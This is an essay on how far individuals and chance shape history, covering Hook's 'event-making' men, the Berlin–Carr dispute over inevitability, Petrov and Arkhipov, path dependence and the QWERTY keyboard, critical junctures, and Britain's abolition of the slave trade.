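In a review of Hook that the Marxists Internet Archive files under the Trinidadian historian C. L. R. James, A.A.B. concedes it is an undeniable truth that the Bolsheviks took the wrong road until Lenin came and that nobody else could have set them right. But he denies that Lenin was an accident. He argues that Lenin insisted revolution was a profession because three generations of Russians had practised it more or less as one, and that Lenin built a disciplined party because Russians had tried every other kind and failed. Hook put Lenin's confidence and timing down to his character, but in A.A.B.'s view they came from the same tradition.

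Trotsky called Lenin a product of the whole past of Russian history. Hook argued that this past could equally explain the Bolsheviks' success with Lenin and their failure without him. He was right, because we can know where Lenin's abilities came from without knowing whether anyone else had them. William James had made much the same complaint about Spencer.

A.A.B. has a stronger argument about the alternatives. Hook imagined that, without October, Russia would probably have become a constitutional republic on the French or British model, with advanced social legislation and some publicly owned industry. A.A.B. replies that the Russian middle class had never been able to lead the country. The court twice dismissed Sergei Witte, its ablest reforming minister. The moderate socialists socialised nothing in the seven months they had after February. After Kerensky, the last head of the Provisional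 Government, the middle class turned to tsarist generals for leadership. If he is right, Hook's republic was never a serious possibility. October would still not have been inevitable, because the year could also have ended in a military dictatorship.

He also argues that the workers led Lenin. Early in 1917 Lenin despaired of seeing a revolution in his lifetime, and a few weeks later Russian workers overthrew the tsar without him. This is a fair point against the idea that Lenin created the revolution, but the workers had no vote in the Central Committee on 10 October.

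Hook extended his argument well beyond Russia. Without the Bolshevik victory, he thought, the slump that began in the late 1920s would probably have come later and done less damage, fascism would not have become a mass movement, and the Second World War might have been avoided. A.A.B. mocks this reasoning by suggesting it implies that parents should smother any promising boy. The mockery is deserved, because even if each of five steps in such a chain has a 70% chance given the ones before it, all five together have only about a 17% chance. But Hook can be wrong about fascism and still be right about the October Revolution, because the earlier steps don't depend on the later ones.

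Trotsky reached Hook's main conclusion before Hook did. In the *History*, he called Lenin a great link in a chain of objective forces, but would not say confidently that the party would have found its way without him. He was blunter in his diary for 25 March 1935, where he wrote that October would still have happened if he had been absent from the capital in 1917, provided Lenin was there. If both had been absent, the Bolshevik leaders would have prevented it. He doubted that he could have overcome their resistance without Lenin.

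Trotsky was not a neutral witness. He was in exile, Stalin was having the history of 1917 rewritten, and an account in which Lenin saved the revolution from its other leaders reflected badly on Stalin. Weekly Worker's *A hundred years is enough* counts "Lenin against Kamenev and most other Bolshevik leaders" among the legends of a Lenin cult, and attributes this one to Trotsky. But in the diary entry Trotsky gives himself a smaller role than he might have claimed, and he contradicts the view of history he had defended all his life.

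The contradiction bothered Isaac Deutscher, Trotsky's biographer. In *The Prophet Outcast* (1963), he argued that Trotsky had fallen for the optical illusion Plekhanov described and underestimated Lenin's possible substitutes. Deutscher pointed out that the Chinese and Yugoslav revolutions had since succeeded under leaders he considered lesser men. He added that if the greatest revolution in history could not have happened without one leader, Marxists would have no grounds for condemning the cult of leaders.

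The last of these arguments shows only that Trotsky's conclusion was embarrassing for Marxists. The comparison with China and Yugoslavia is stronger, since it suggests that revolutions don't require a Lenin, but like Engels's list of great men it includes only successes. The illusion is real, but Trotsky had an answer to it. Plekhanov's reserve generals never had a chance to show what they would do, whereas several of Lenin's possible replacements argued for waiting in October 1917.

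### Petrov and Arkhipov

Lenin spent his adult life trying to reach the position he held in 1917, whereas two Soviet officers in the Cold War were in a position to prevent disaster largely by chance.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later told the *Washington Post* that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and that he had put the odds of a false alarm at about even. Ground radar showed nothing, and investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

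Experts disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several systems, including radar. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and both governments were unusually suspicious.

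Petrov believed that a replacement would have acted differently. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, while he alone had a civilian education. That is plausible, but it is only his opinion, and some of his colleagues might also have doubted that the United States would attack with just five missiles. If 90% of replacements would have reported an attack, and such a report had a 1% chance of leading to a Soviet launch, Petrov's presence reduced the chance of nuclear war that night by 0.9 percentage points. That would be an enormous service, but he would most likely not count as eventful under Hook's definition, because events would probably have followed much the same course without him.

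On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know that one of its torpedoes had a nuclear warhead. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare that torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after talking to the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

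Orlov's story is the main source for this scene, and Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, doubted it. Arkhipov's account, from 1997, places the danger after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired past its tower and a commander could easily have thought he was under attack. Standing orders required permission from Moscow to fire the torpedo. Popular versions say that all three officers had to agree, but it is not clear that any written rule gave Arkhipov a veto. No one knows how President Kennedy would have responded if a nuclear torpedo had destroyed American ships.

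Arkhipov was on B-59 only because the brigade's staff had to travel on one submarine or another. Without him, probably no one would have taken his place, and Savitsky would have decided with the political officer alone. Two of the other submarines, B-36 and B-130, also carried a nuclear torpedo and had no senior brigade officer aboard. American ships hunted both until they surfaced, and neither captain fired. These are only two cases, and both submarines surfaced a few days after B-59, when the worst of the crisis had passed, but they suggest that Savitsky would probably have held back even without Arkhipov.

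If he would not have, Arkhipov may meet Hook's test of ability as well as the test of consequences. He had served on the submarine K-19 during its reactor accident in 1961, which presumably gave his advice weight with a frightened captain. But he also outranked most of the people on board and happened to be on the right boat. Ability and position both helped, and Hook's definition gives no rule for dividing the credit between them.

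### Heroes in a democracy

Hook did not admire event-making people as Carlyle had. Someone able to redirect history may do so against the majority's wishes, and will often feel entitled to. He concluded that a democratic community must "be eternally on guard" against such a person, though it may need one in an emergency. He wanted democracies to keep their leaders under institutional control and to find more of their heroes among teachers, scientists and artists. Rumbold took from the book that the danger had grown, because fast communications and state control of the economy had centralised power.

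A.A.B. thought that talk of democratic checks was nonsense. He wrote that people in desperate trouble accept a hero and give him whatever power he asks for, so a theory that makes heroes decisive prepares the way for fascism. He thought the only real barrier was an organised working class, whose leaders would shun despotic power "like poison" even when they could easily seize it, and he gave Lenin as an example.

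## Berlin and Carr on inevitability and chance

In 1916 the Cambridge historian J. B. Bury published the essay "Cleopatra's Nose". He understood chance as the collision of two independent chains of causes. The Spectator (1930) found the essay witty and summarised it as advice to historians to admit the importance of individuals such as Cleopatra, Napoleon and St Paul.

The death of King Alexander of Greece in the autumn of 1920 fits Bury's definition well. A pet monkey bit him, for reasons unrelated to Greece's war against the Turkish nationalists, and he died of the infected wound. His death reopened a quarrel over the throne, the government lost an election a few weeks later, and Greece went on to lose the war. Winston Churchill attributed a quarter of a million deaths to the bite.

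Chance of this kind is compatible with determinism, though Bury didn't commit himself on whether determinism is true. *The Historical Scholarship of John Bagnell Bury* (Huxley, 1976) reports that Bury said he was a determinist on some days and an indeterminist on others.

Any two causal chains probably share a cause if one goes back far enough, so it is more useful to call them independent if knowing about one would not have helped anybody predict the other. Gibbon's example of the Ottoman sultan Bajazet, whose gout stopped him from marching into central Europe, may not pass this test, because the gout could have come from the rich food that his conquests paid for.

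### Berlin's argument

Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, lived through the 1917 revolution in Petrograd as a child. In 1953 he gave a lecture that he published the next year as *Historical Inevitability*. According to Isaiah Berlin Online, its original title was "History as an Alibi", which better describes his complaint that historians who attribute events to vast impersonal forces provide an excuse for the people who brought them about.

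His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If everything in history is determined, nobody could have acted differently.
2. Praise and blame make sense only for people who could have acted differently.
3. So if everything in history is determined, praise and blame make no sense.
4. Historians cannot describe what people did without judging them to some extent.
5. Nobody has shown that everything in history is determined.
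6. Historians therefore have no good reason to write as if it were.

*A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin's philosophy of history* (Maar, 2020) collects the passages that support these steps. On praise and blame, Berlin wrote that if determinism were true, Caesar, Cromwell and Hitler would be like floods and earthquakes. We could admire or fear them, but denouncing them would be "as sensible as addressing sermons to a tree".

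Berlin also argued that historians cannot avoid judgement, because they describe people in terms of character, motives and intentions, and it is hard to do this without evaluating them. Even a historian who warns against judging the ancients by modern standards does so because it would be unfair, and we worry about being fair only to people we hold responsible for their actions. Berlin thought that in a fully determined world, a statement about Attila could be true or false but not just or unjust.

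Berlin then attacked the theories that make history look determined. In some, events happen in order to reach a goal, and in others they reflect a timeless pattern behind appearances. He thought believers in goals and patterns ruled out purposeless events before looking at the evidence. Proponents of a third kind of theory expect to find laws of history like those of physics, but whether history has such regularities was in dispute.

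The historian Christopher Dawson complained that Berlin used the same argument against theories that had little in common. A follower of Hegel, who thinks that a spirit reveals itself in history, and a behaviourist, who would study human societies as one studies termites, may both be wrong, but for different reasons. Maar adds that Berlin misread Hegel. Hegel did think that by Caesar's time the Roman Republic was bound to fall, but on Maar's reading, the survival of the Roman state depended on what Caesar freely chose to do.

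### Carr's reply

E. H. Carr, a former diplomat who was writing a long history of Soviet Russia, replied quickly with "History and Morals", which the *Times Literary Supplement* printed as an anonymous leading article on 17 December 1954. A month later Trotsky's biographer Isaac Deutscher reviewed Berlin's lecture in the *Observer* under the title "Determinists All".

Carr gave his full answer in *What Is History?*, the Cambridge lectures he published in 1961. He argues that everyone takes determinism for granted in daily life. Suppose you often meet a colleague called Smith and exchange remarks about the weather. One morning Smith replies with a violent attack on your appearance. You would look for a cause, such as trouble with his wife, rather than take the attack as proof that his will is free.

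You might still blame Smith, because the outburst came from his own personality and nobody forced it on him. Carr concludes that causes and moral responsibility are separate matters. He points out that criminologists study the causes of crime without assuming that criminals are blameless.

Carr says that when historians call something "inevitable", they usually mean only that it was extremely likely. He found that he had used the word himself about the clash between the Bolsheviks and the Orthodox Church, and he was quite willing to give it up.

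Carr suspected that the complaints about inevitability came from regret. He had seen a talk advertised in Cambridge on whether the Russian Revolution was inevitable, and he noted that the same question about the Wars of the Roses would have sounded like a joke. He argued that nobody wanted to undo the Norman Conquest, but many people had suffered from the Bolshevik victory or still feared its effects. They liked to imagine that Kerensky's government had succeeded, or that the tsar's prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, had had time to complete his land reform, speculation that Carr called a parlour game.

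Carr explained the interest in chance in a similar way. Greeks under Roman rule put Rome's victories down to luck, and students who get third-class degrees think examinations are a lottery.

Carr is probably right about some people's motives, but a question can have a good answer whatever the motives of the person who asks it. He admits that uncovering the sources of a belief does not dispose of it. Bury also doesn't fit Carr's theory very well. He was already stressing chance in 1909, and Huxley describes him as an optimist who declared in a 1914 book that freedom of thought was now assured forever.

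Carr also says that Stolypin's reform could have succeeded only if its causes had been different. This is true of every event, so it doesn't show whether a small change would have been enough or Russia would have had to be transformed. An assassin shot Stolypin at the Kiev opera in 1911, and Stolypin might have lived if the man had aimed less well. It is harder to say whether he would then have kept his job, and whether a few more years of reform could have prevented a revolution in a country at war.

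### Robinson's cigarettes and Lenin's death

Carr thought that accidents mattered. Marx had written that they only speed up or slow down the general course of development, and that they compensate for one another. Carr thought it was juggling with words to say that an accident could delay events without altering them, and he saw no reason why another accident should make up for Lenin's early death. He did not think "accident" was always just a name for what we have not yet understood, but he agreed that it sometimes is. The planets, for example, got their name, which means "wanderers", before anyone understood their movements.

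Carr himself argued that accidents change history but do not belong in the historian's explanation of it. He illustrated this with an invented traffic accident. Jones has had too much to drink at a party. He drives home in a car with defective brakes, and at a blind corner he kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. At the police station, people discuss whether to blame the drink, the brakes or the corner. Two distinguished gentlemen, presumably Popper and Berlin, burst in and insist that Robinson died because he had run out of cigarettes.

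Carr agrees that Robinson would have lived if he hadn't gone out for cigarettes. But he rejects this as an explanation of the death, because we can reduce road deaths by discouraging drunk driving, inspecting brakes or rebuilding corners, and not by stopping people from smoking. He calls causes like drink "rational" because they apply to other cases and we can learn from them. He thinks we can learn nothing from an "accidental" cause like the cigarettes.

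Carr treats Lenin's death in January 1924 in the same way. He would explain the Soviet leaders' fights with one another through the 1920s by their disagreements over how fast to industrialise and how to get peasants to grow grain for the towns, or even by their personal ambitions, since similar causes operate in other countries. Lenin's death had consequences, but Carr does not consider it a "real" cause in this sense.

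Berlin had already replied to Carr's remarks on determinism and moral judgement in letters to *The Listener*, the BBC's magazine, in 1961, so his *New Statesman* review of Carr's book, *Mr Carr's Big Battalions* (Berlin, 1962), concentrated on other matters. Berlin asked whether Churchill's death before 1939 or Stalin's before 1924 would have interested only biographers with no sense of history.

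Churchill nearly died before 1939 in much the same way as Robinson. In December 1931 he looked the wrong way while crossing Fifth Avenue in New York, and a car knocked him down. The cause that generalises is that visitors from countries that drive on the left tend to look the wrong way in America. Knowing this can help prevent road accidents, but it does not help us work out what Britain would have done in 1940 without Churchill. How widely a cause applies therefore does not determine how much it matters to history.

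*History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr*, a recent essay in Carr's defence, tries to strengthen his distinction with the idea of invariance. One cause is more invariant than another if it produces the same effect in a wider range of situations. Jones's drunk driving could have killed somebody even if Robinson had stayed at home, whereas Robinson's errand would probably have been harmless without a drunk driver. The essay compares Jones's driving to setting a trap, because it made many ordinary actions dangerous. On this account, rational causes are useful because they are invariant, and Carr was wrong to make usefulness the test.

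This improves on Carr, but the comparison uses a different outcome for each cause. The first is whether Jones would have killed *somebody* if Robinson had not gone out for cigarettes, and the second is whether *Robinson* would have died without Jones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drunk Jones has a 1% chance of killing Robinson if Robinson goes out, and a 4% chance of killing some other pedestrian whether or not Robinson goes out. If Jones were sober, both risks would be a tenth as large.

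| Outcome that evening | Difference made by the cigarettes | Difference made by the drink |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson dies | 1 point | 0.9 points |
| Jones kills a pedestrian | 1 point | 4.5 points |

The cigarettes matter slightly more than the drink to Robinson's death, while the drink matters much more to the chance that Jones kills someone. A road authority has good reason to care about that general risk. But historians often ask about a particular outcome, such as why Stalin came to rule the Soviet Union, and an accident may be as important as anything else in explaining it.

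Whether a cause generalises also depends on how we describe it. Lenin's fatal stroke in January 1924 was a single event, but we can also describe it as the death of a dominant leader without an agreed successor, which has happened in many countries, so a historian can compare what followed. Carr himself says a historian might name, as one cause of the 1917 revolution, the fact that Lenin knew his own mind and nobody on the other side did. If Lenin's presence can help to explain 1917, his absence can presumably help to explain the years after 1924.

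The defence accepts that Carr probably exaggerated when he left accidental causes out of explanations altogether. It also argues that he must give up his hostility to might-have-beens, because he relies on one when he agrees that Robinson would have lived if he had not run out of cigarettes.

Leaving accidents out can also make an outcome look more inevitable than it was. Suppose general conditions gave a revolution a 30% chance, and an accident then raised it to 90%. A historian who describes only the conditions will have trouble explaining why the revolution happened, and will be tempted to exaggerate how strong those conditions were. Carr's rule may be a sensible way to choose what to write about, but a book that follows it isn't evidence that accidents made little difference.

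### What history is for

Carr's rule follows from his view of why people study history. He compares a historian's account to a working model, which leaves out most of reality so that people can understand and act on what remains. Hewitson (2014), in *History and Causality*, notes that this approach requires comparison, because historians have to ask whether a cause could also operate in other countries and periods.

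The philosopher Michael Oakeshott objected that Carr was deciding on the meaning of history before doing the research. The essay in Carr's defence answers that historians always begin with generalisations and correct them as they go. In one of Carr's examples, the evidence is unclear on whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, so a historian asks whether rulers of the time habitually killed their rivals. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap, as long as the historian is prepared to find that Richard was an exception.

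Berlin objected that Carr had turned history into sociology. He argued that a sociologist treats a fact about an individual only as a sample or an example, whereas a historian can be interested in it for its own sake. Lenin's conscious motives are a proper subject for a historian, even if no one else ever has the same motives again.

Maar's discussion of the 1929 stock market crash suggests that both personal and impersonal causes can matter. Economic and social conditions mostly explain why several speculators killed themselves after the crash, but to explain why one New York banker, J. J. Riordan, did so, we also need to know about his personality and his earlier decisions. Maar concludes that no one can settle in advance which kind of cause deserves more attention, because it depends on the question. This seems right, and it means that Carr and Berlin were often answering different questions.

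Even by Carr's practical standard, people can learn from accidents. The sunlight that triggered the false alarm on Stanislav Petrov's shift in 1983 had nothing to do with the politics of the Cold War, so the incident was the kind of collision Bury described. Engineers could still use it to design a better warning system. More generally, an accident can show that a government or an army depends too heavily on one person or one machine.

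Berlin also accused Carr of writing history for the winners, and his title alludes to the old saying that God is on the side of the big battalions. Carr measured progress by goals that people can define only as they approach them. Berlin replied that, on this view, the right goals are whatever people turn out to achieve. Carr's defender partly agrees, and suggests that historians should argue for the goals they think desirable instead of waiting to see which ones prevail.

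Berlin wanted historians to see events through the eyes of both sides, the Greeks and the Persians, or the Reds and the Whites in the Russian Civil War. The reason is practical as well as moral, because the losing side's plans and resources are some of the best evidence of what else could have happened. A historian who ignores them will find few alternatives, whether or not any existed.

### Free will and responsibility

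In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), a collection that included *Historical Inevitability*, Berlin said he had claimed that the arguments for determinism were inconclusive, not that determinism was false. He had also claimed that if people really came to believe it, they would have to drastically change how they talk about choice and responsibility. The story about Smith doesn't refute this, because Berlin could agree that Smith's outburst had causes and still ask why we should blame Smith if he could not have kept his temper.

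Maar's main criticism is that *Historical Inevitability* never considers compatibilism, the view that an action can be both determined and free. Many compatibilists say that people act freely when they act on their own beliefs and desires, even if earlier causes produced them. Carr's remark that Smith's outburst came from his own personality is a rough version of this. Berlin did discuss compatibilism in 1969 but rejected it because he thought a choice fixed by earlier causes was not free in the sense that blame requires.

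The best-known argument against Berlin comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who published it in the same year. In Frankfurt's example, a man has decided to shoot his enemy. Unknown to him, somebody called Black also wants the enemy dead and can control the man's mind. If the man shows any sign of wavering, Black will make him shoot. The man never wavers and shoots for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. The man could not have avoided shooting, yet most people would say he is to blame. If they are right, Berlin was wrong to assume that only people who could have acted differently deserve blame.

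Frankfurt's critics reply that the man did have an alternative, since he could have wavered, and philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough to defend Berlin's assumption. Even if determinism were false, that would not help Berlin much. Maar borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who imagines putting a tiny roulette wheel in someone's brain so that chance affects their decisions. Their actions would no longer be fully determined, but it is hard to see how the wheel would make them freer.

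As Ben-Menahem pointed out, historians can argue about inevitability without settling this first. For example, Plekhanov claimed that another general would have ruled France if Bonaparte had died, and this is compatible with Bonaparte having been entirely free to refuse. The other generals are in roughly Black's position, since they make the outcome likely without deciding for Bonaparte.

Berlin had good reason to dislike the use of historical inevitability as an excuse, even if his argument about determinism fails. An official who signs a deportation order cannot excuse himself by saying that his successor would have signed it too. Structural forces do excuse someone when they take away that person's own options. If the treasury is empty and nobody will lend, we can't fairly blame the finance minister for failing to pay the army, though we may be able to blame whoever emptied the treasury.

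## The view that openness varies from one period to another

Plekhanov and Hook disagreed about how much one person can change, but both thought it depends on the situation. Many social scientists have developed this idea into a separate view that structural forces usually decide outcomes, but that in some short periods several outcomes are possible and a choice or an accident can settle which one follows. They add that the result then becomes harder and harder to undo.

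On this view, a moment matters greatly only if its result was open and then became hard to undo. Later events will probably erase a result that is easy to undo. If structural forces had already settled the result, the people involved made little difference, however long it lasted.

### Path dependence and the Pólya urn

A process is path dependent if early steps raise the odds of later steps in the same direction. The standard illustration is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely.

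The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The same holds for black, so the first two draws can go as follows:

- two reds: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- one of each, in either order: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3
- two blacks: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The urn now has four balls, and it is equally likely to have one, two or three red ones. Every possible number of red balls remains equally likely as the draws continue. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every value of k. When the urn has 100 balls, it is as likely to have one red ball as 50 or 99. The share of red can therefore settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

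The share of red does settle, though. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while a draw from an urn with 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nothing pulls the share back towards half, because when 70% of the balls are red, the next draw has a 70% chance of being red. From 700 red balls and 300 black ones, the share will typically end up within about 1.5 points of 70%, however long the drawing goes on. Bringing it straight back to half would take 400 black draws in a row, whereas after the first draw one ball of the other colour would have been enough. The aggregation argument for structural forces therefore fails here, because early accidents don't cancel out.

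Path dependence also differs from sensitivity to initial conditions, as a commentary from SFI Press points out. Every run of the urn starts with the same two balls, so the differences between runs can't come from the initial conditions. They are an example of unpredictability in Beatty's sense.

### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he showed that when technologies have this property, chance can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best.

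A simplified version of his model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order. One kind values A at 10 and B at 6, the other has the opposite tastes, and each technology gains one point of value for everyone each time someone adopts it. At first, people buy the technology they prefer. But once A is five adopters ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, so everyone buys A from then on. The same is true of B if it gets five ahead. With equal numbers of each kind of buyer, it takes 25 purchases on average for one technology to gain that lead. Even someone who knew every buyer's tastes could not predict which one it would be. Arthur had already concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that small events "are not always averaged away".

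The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when neighbouring typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, swung up in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington began making his machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars soon removed the need for the layout, and some used a keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, could spell over 70% of English words.

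QWERTY won anyway, and David gave three reasons. First, a typewriter was worth more if typists knew its layout, and typists did better to learn the layout that most offices owned. Second, each new user made the system cheaper for the next. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change their keys at little cost. Touch typing had begun on Remington's QWERTY machines in the late 1880s, so the main rival manufacturers adapted to the typists and began offering QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. David compared this to a modified Pólya urn in which a colour's advantage grows faster than its share, so that nearly all the balls end up one colour.

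David also thought that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. August Dvorak had patented a different layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, reports that fourteen typists in the Navy study who retrained on Dvorak improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who retrained on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid much of that group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according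 to one account, ran the experiment.

Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that estimated Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%. A typist who became 4% faster and typed for two hours a day would need about four years of work to save the 83 hours that the Navy's typists spent retraining, so most people would reasonably choose not to switch.

The economist Neil Kay also disputes that QWERTY began as an accident. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he counted the letter pairs in *A Tale of Two Cities* that would have used neighbouring typebars on an 1896 Remington. QWERTY gave 158 such pairs, Dvorak 5,099 and an alphabetical layout 9,649. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) go further and call the layout part of a deliberate business strategy. They examined about 600 of the inventors' letters and papers, found few references to keyboard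 design, and think secrecy is the likely reason. The small number of references is equally consistent with the inventors regarding the layout as a minor repair.

Kay's count is good evidence that QWERTY suited the machines of its time, but it doesn't explain why people still use the layout on laptops, which have no typebars. David replied to his critics in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that a process can be path dependent without producing a market failure, and that a market can fail without path dependence. He is right, and the general idea survives the criticism. But QWERTY is still a weaker example than its fame suggests, because if the alternatives are hardly better, we can learn little from its survival about how strong a lock-in can be.

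Railway gauges are probably a better case. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists adopted the idea of path dependence but focused more on how a path begins. The sociologist James Mahoney treats a sequence as path dependent if it starts with a contingent event, meaning one that existing theory could not have predicted, and then follows a fairly predictable course. In some sequences, the early choice reinforces itself because people benefit from it, believe in it or gain the power to defend it. In others, each event provokes a reaction, and the sequence may end far from where it started.

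Mahoney applied this to Central America, where nineteenth-century liberal governments had to decide how to reform landholding and the state. Guatemala and El Salvador chose radical reforms, with large estates and a strong army to control the workforce, and both later had harsh military regimes. Costa Rica chose milder reforms and became a democracy. A sceptic can reply that Costa Rica already had more small farmers and fewer people to coerce, so the choice may itself have had structural causes.

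*The Study of Critical Junctures*, a 2007 paper by the political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen, defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, so a decade could be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one a year later. It must also be a juncture for a particular outcome, since a crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its courts unchanged.

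Capoccia and Kelemen thought that political scientists had borrowed too much from economics. Arthur had imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers gradually settle on one side of the road, perhaps because of where a few dogs happened to run. Capoccia and Kelemen pointed out that, in reality, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread driving on the right through much of Europe. Politics has fewer players than a market, and some of them can impose their choice on everyone else.

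Their definition does not require a juncture to produce change. A crisis in which a government nearly falls and then recovers still counts if the government could really have fallen. Capoccia's research on Europe between the wars includes democracies that survived their crises as well as ones that collapsed. A researcher who studied only the collapses could easily mistake something that happens in every crisis for the cause of collapse.

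Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a way to score how critical a juncture was:

Score = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. If a ten-year juncture raises the probability of an outcome a century later from 20% to 90%, the score is about 1.5. Using the lowest probability allows near misses to count, because a democracy whose chance of survival falls from 95% to 40% and then recovers still has a jump of 55 points.

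They offer the score as an aid to thought and don't expect historians to calculate it. But it leaves out the part of their definition that matters most here, which is whether people's choices affect the outcome. An invading army might raise the probability of a new constitution from 20% to 90% whatever the local politicians did, and the score would be the same as if the politicians' own decisions had raised it.

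### Recognising a juncture before it ends

Historians usually find a juncture by starting from a lasting result and working backwards to its origin. They almost always find one this way, since any institution has a beginning and somebody made decisions at the time. Suppose a hundred crises each had a 10% chance of leaving a lasting change. A historian who studies only the ten or so that did will find dramatic choices in all of them, and may never notice similar choices in the other ninety. Fioretos adds in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* that too much attention to such moments can hide the real reasons for later outcomes.

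If people can identify junctures only afterwards, the intermediate position may amount to no more than the claim that choices mattered whenever they turned out to matter. To avoid this, Capoccia and Kelemen propose reconstructing what the people involved could see at the time, including the options they considered and rejected. This helps, but historians still begin with a crisis they have chosen.

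The theory implies signs that an observer could look for in advance. The old rules should have lapsed, or the people who normally enforce them should be divided. More than one option should have backers with the means to carry it out. Minor events should be causing large swings in votes or alliances, just as one draw can noticeably change the mix in an urn with few balls. There should also be some reason to expect the choice to become difficult to reverse, such as a treaty about to be signed or an expensive system that others will soon build around. A country can be in turmoil for years without any such reason, in which case no single decision may matter much.

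People often believe they are living through a turning point, so their sense of crisis is weak evidence that they are. A fair test would have observers name the institution and the open period beforehand, then count how many of the named periods left lasting effects and how many lasting changes came from periods nobody had named.

### Britain's abolition of the slave trade

In 1783 English Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade. Lord North, then a leading minister, praised their humanity but said that the trade had become necessary to almost every nation in Europe. In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign for its abolition. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the Lords did not act. In 1796 an abolition bill failed in the Commons by 74 votes to 70, while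 several of its supporters were reportedly at the opera. In 1807 the Commons voted for abolition by 283 to 16.

The older structural explanation is economic. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the slave trade once its Caribbean colonies had declined and industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), using figures on trade and sugar production to argue that the slave colonies were valuable and still growing when Parliament abolished the trade, and that they declined afterward. His title refers to Britain destroying a profitable part of its own economy.

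Later historians have defended a more modest version of Williams's argument. David Ryden, for example, stresses a glut of sugar and planters' falling profits just before 1807. That may help to explain why the bill passed that year, but a bad sugar market is a weak reason to give up the slave trade permanently. Drescher seems to have shown at least that economic interest didn't make abolition inevitable.

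Christopher Leslie Brown asks in *Moral Capital* (2006) why Britain had an antislavery campaign at all. Many people there disliked slavery long before 1787, but very few tried to do anything about it. Brown attributes the campaign to the American Revolution. During the war, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after their defeat, the British had reason to prove their virtue. The war also separated the planters of the Caribbean from those of Virginia and the Carolinas. If the mainland colonies had remained in the empire, a much larger group of slaveholders could have resisted Parliament together. Brown concludes that the campaign might easily never have happened.

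Smaller accidents played a part too. Thomas Clarkson, who did much of the committee's research, took up the subject because Cambridge's vice-chancellor had set it for a Latin essay prize in 1785, and Clarkson wanted to win. But the Quakers had begun organising before he wrote his essay, so his absence would probably have weakened the campaign without preventing it.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools and sets. He argues that if abolition depended on an unusual campaign, the moral values that most people now take for granted may also be contingent, and a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery was a real possibility.

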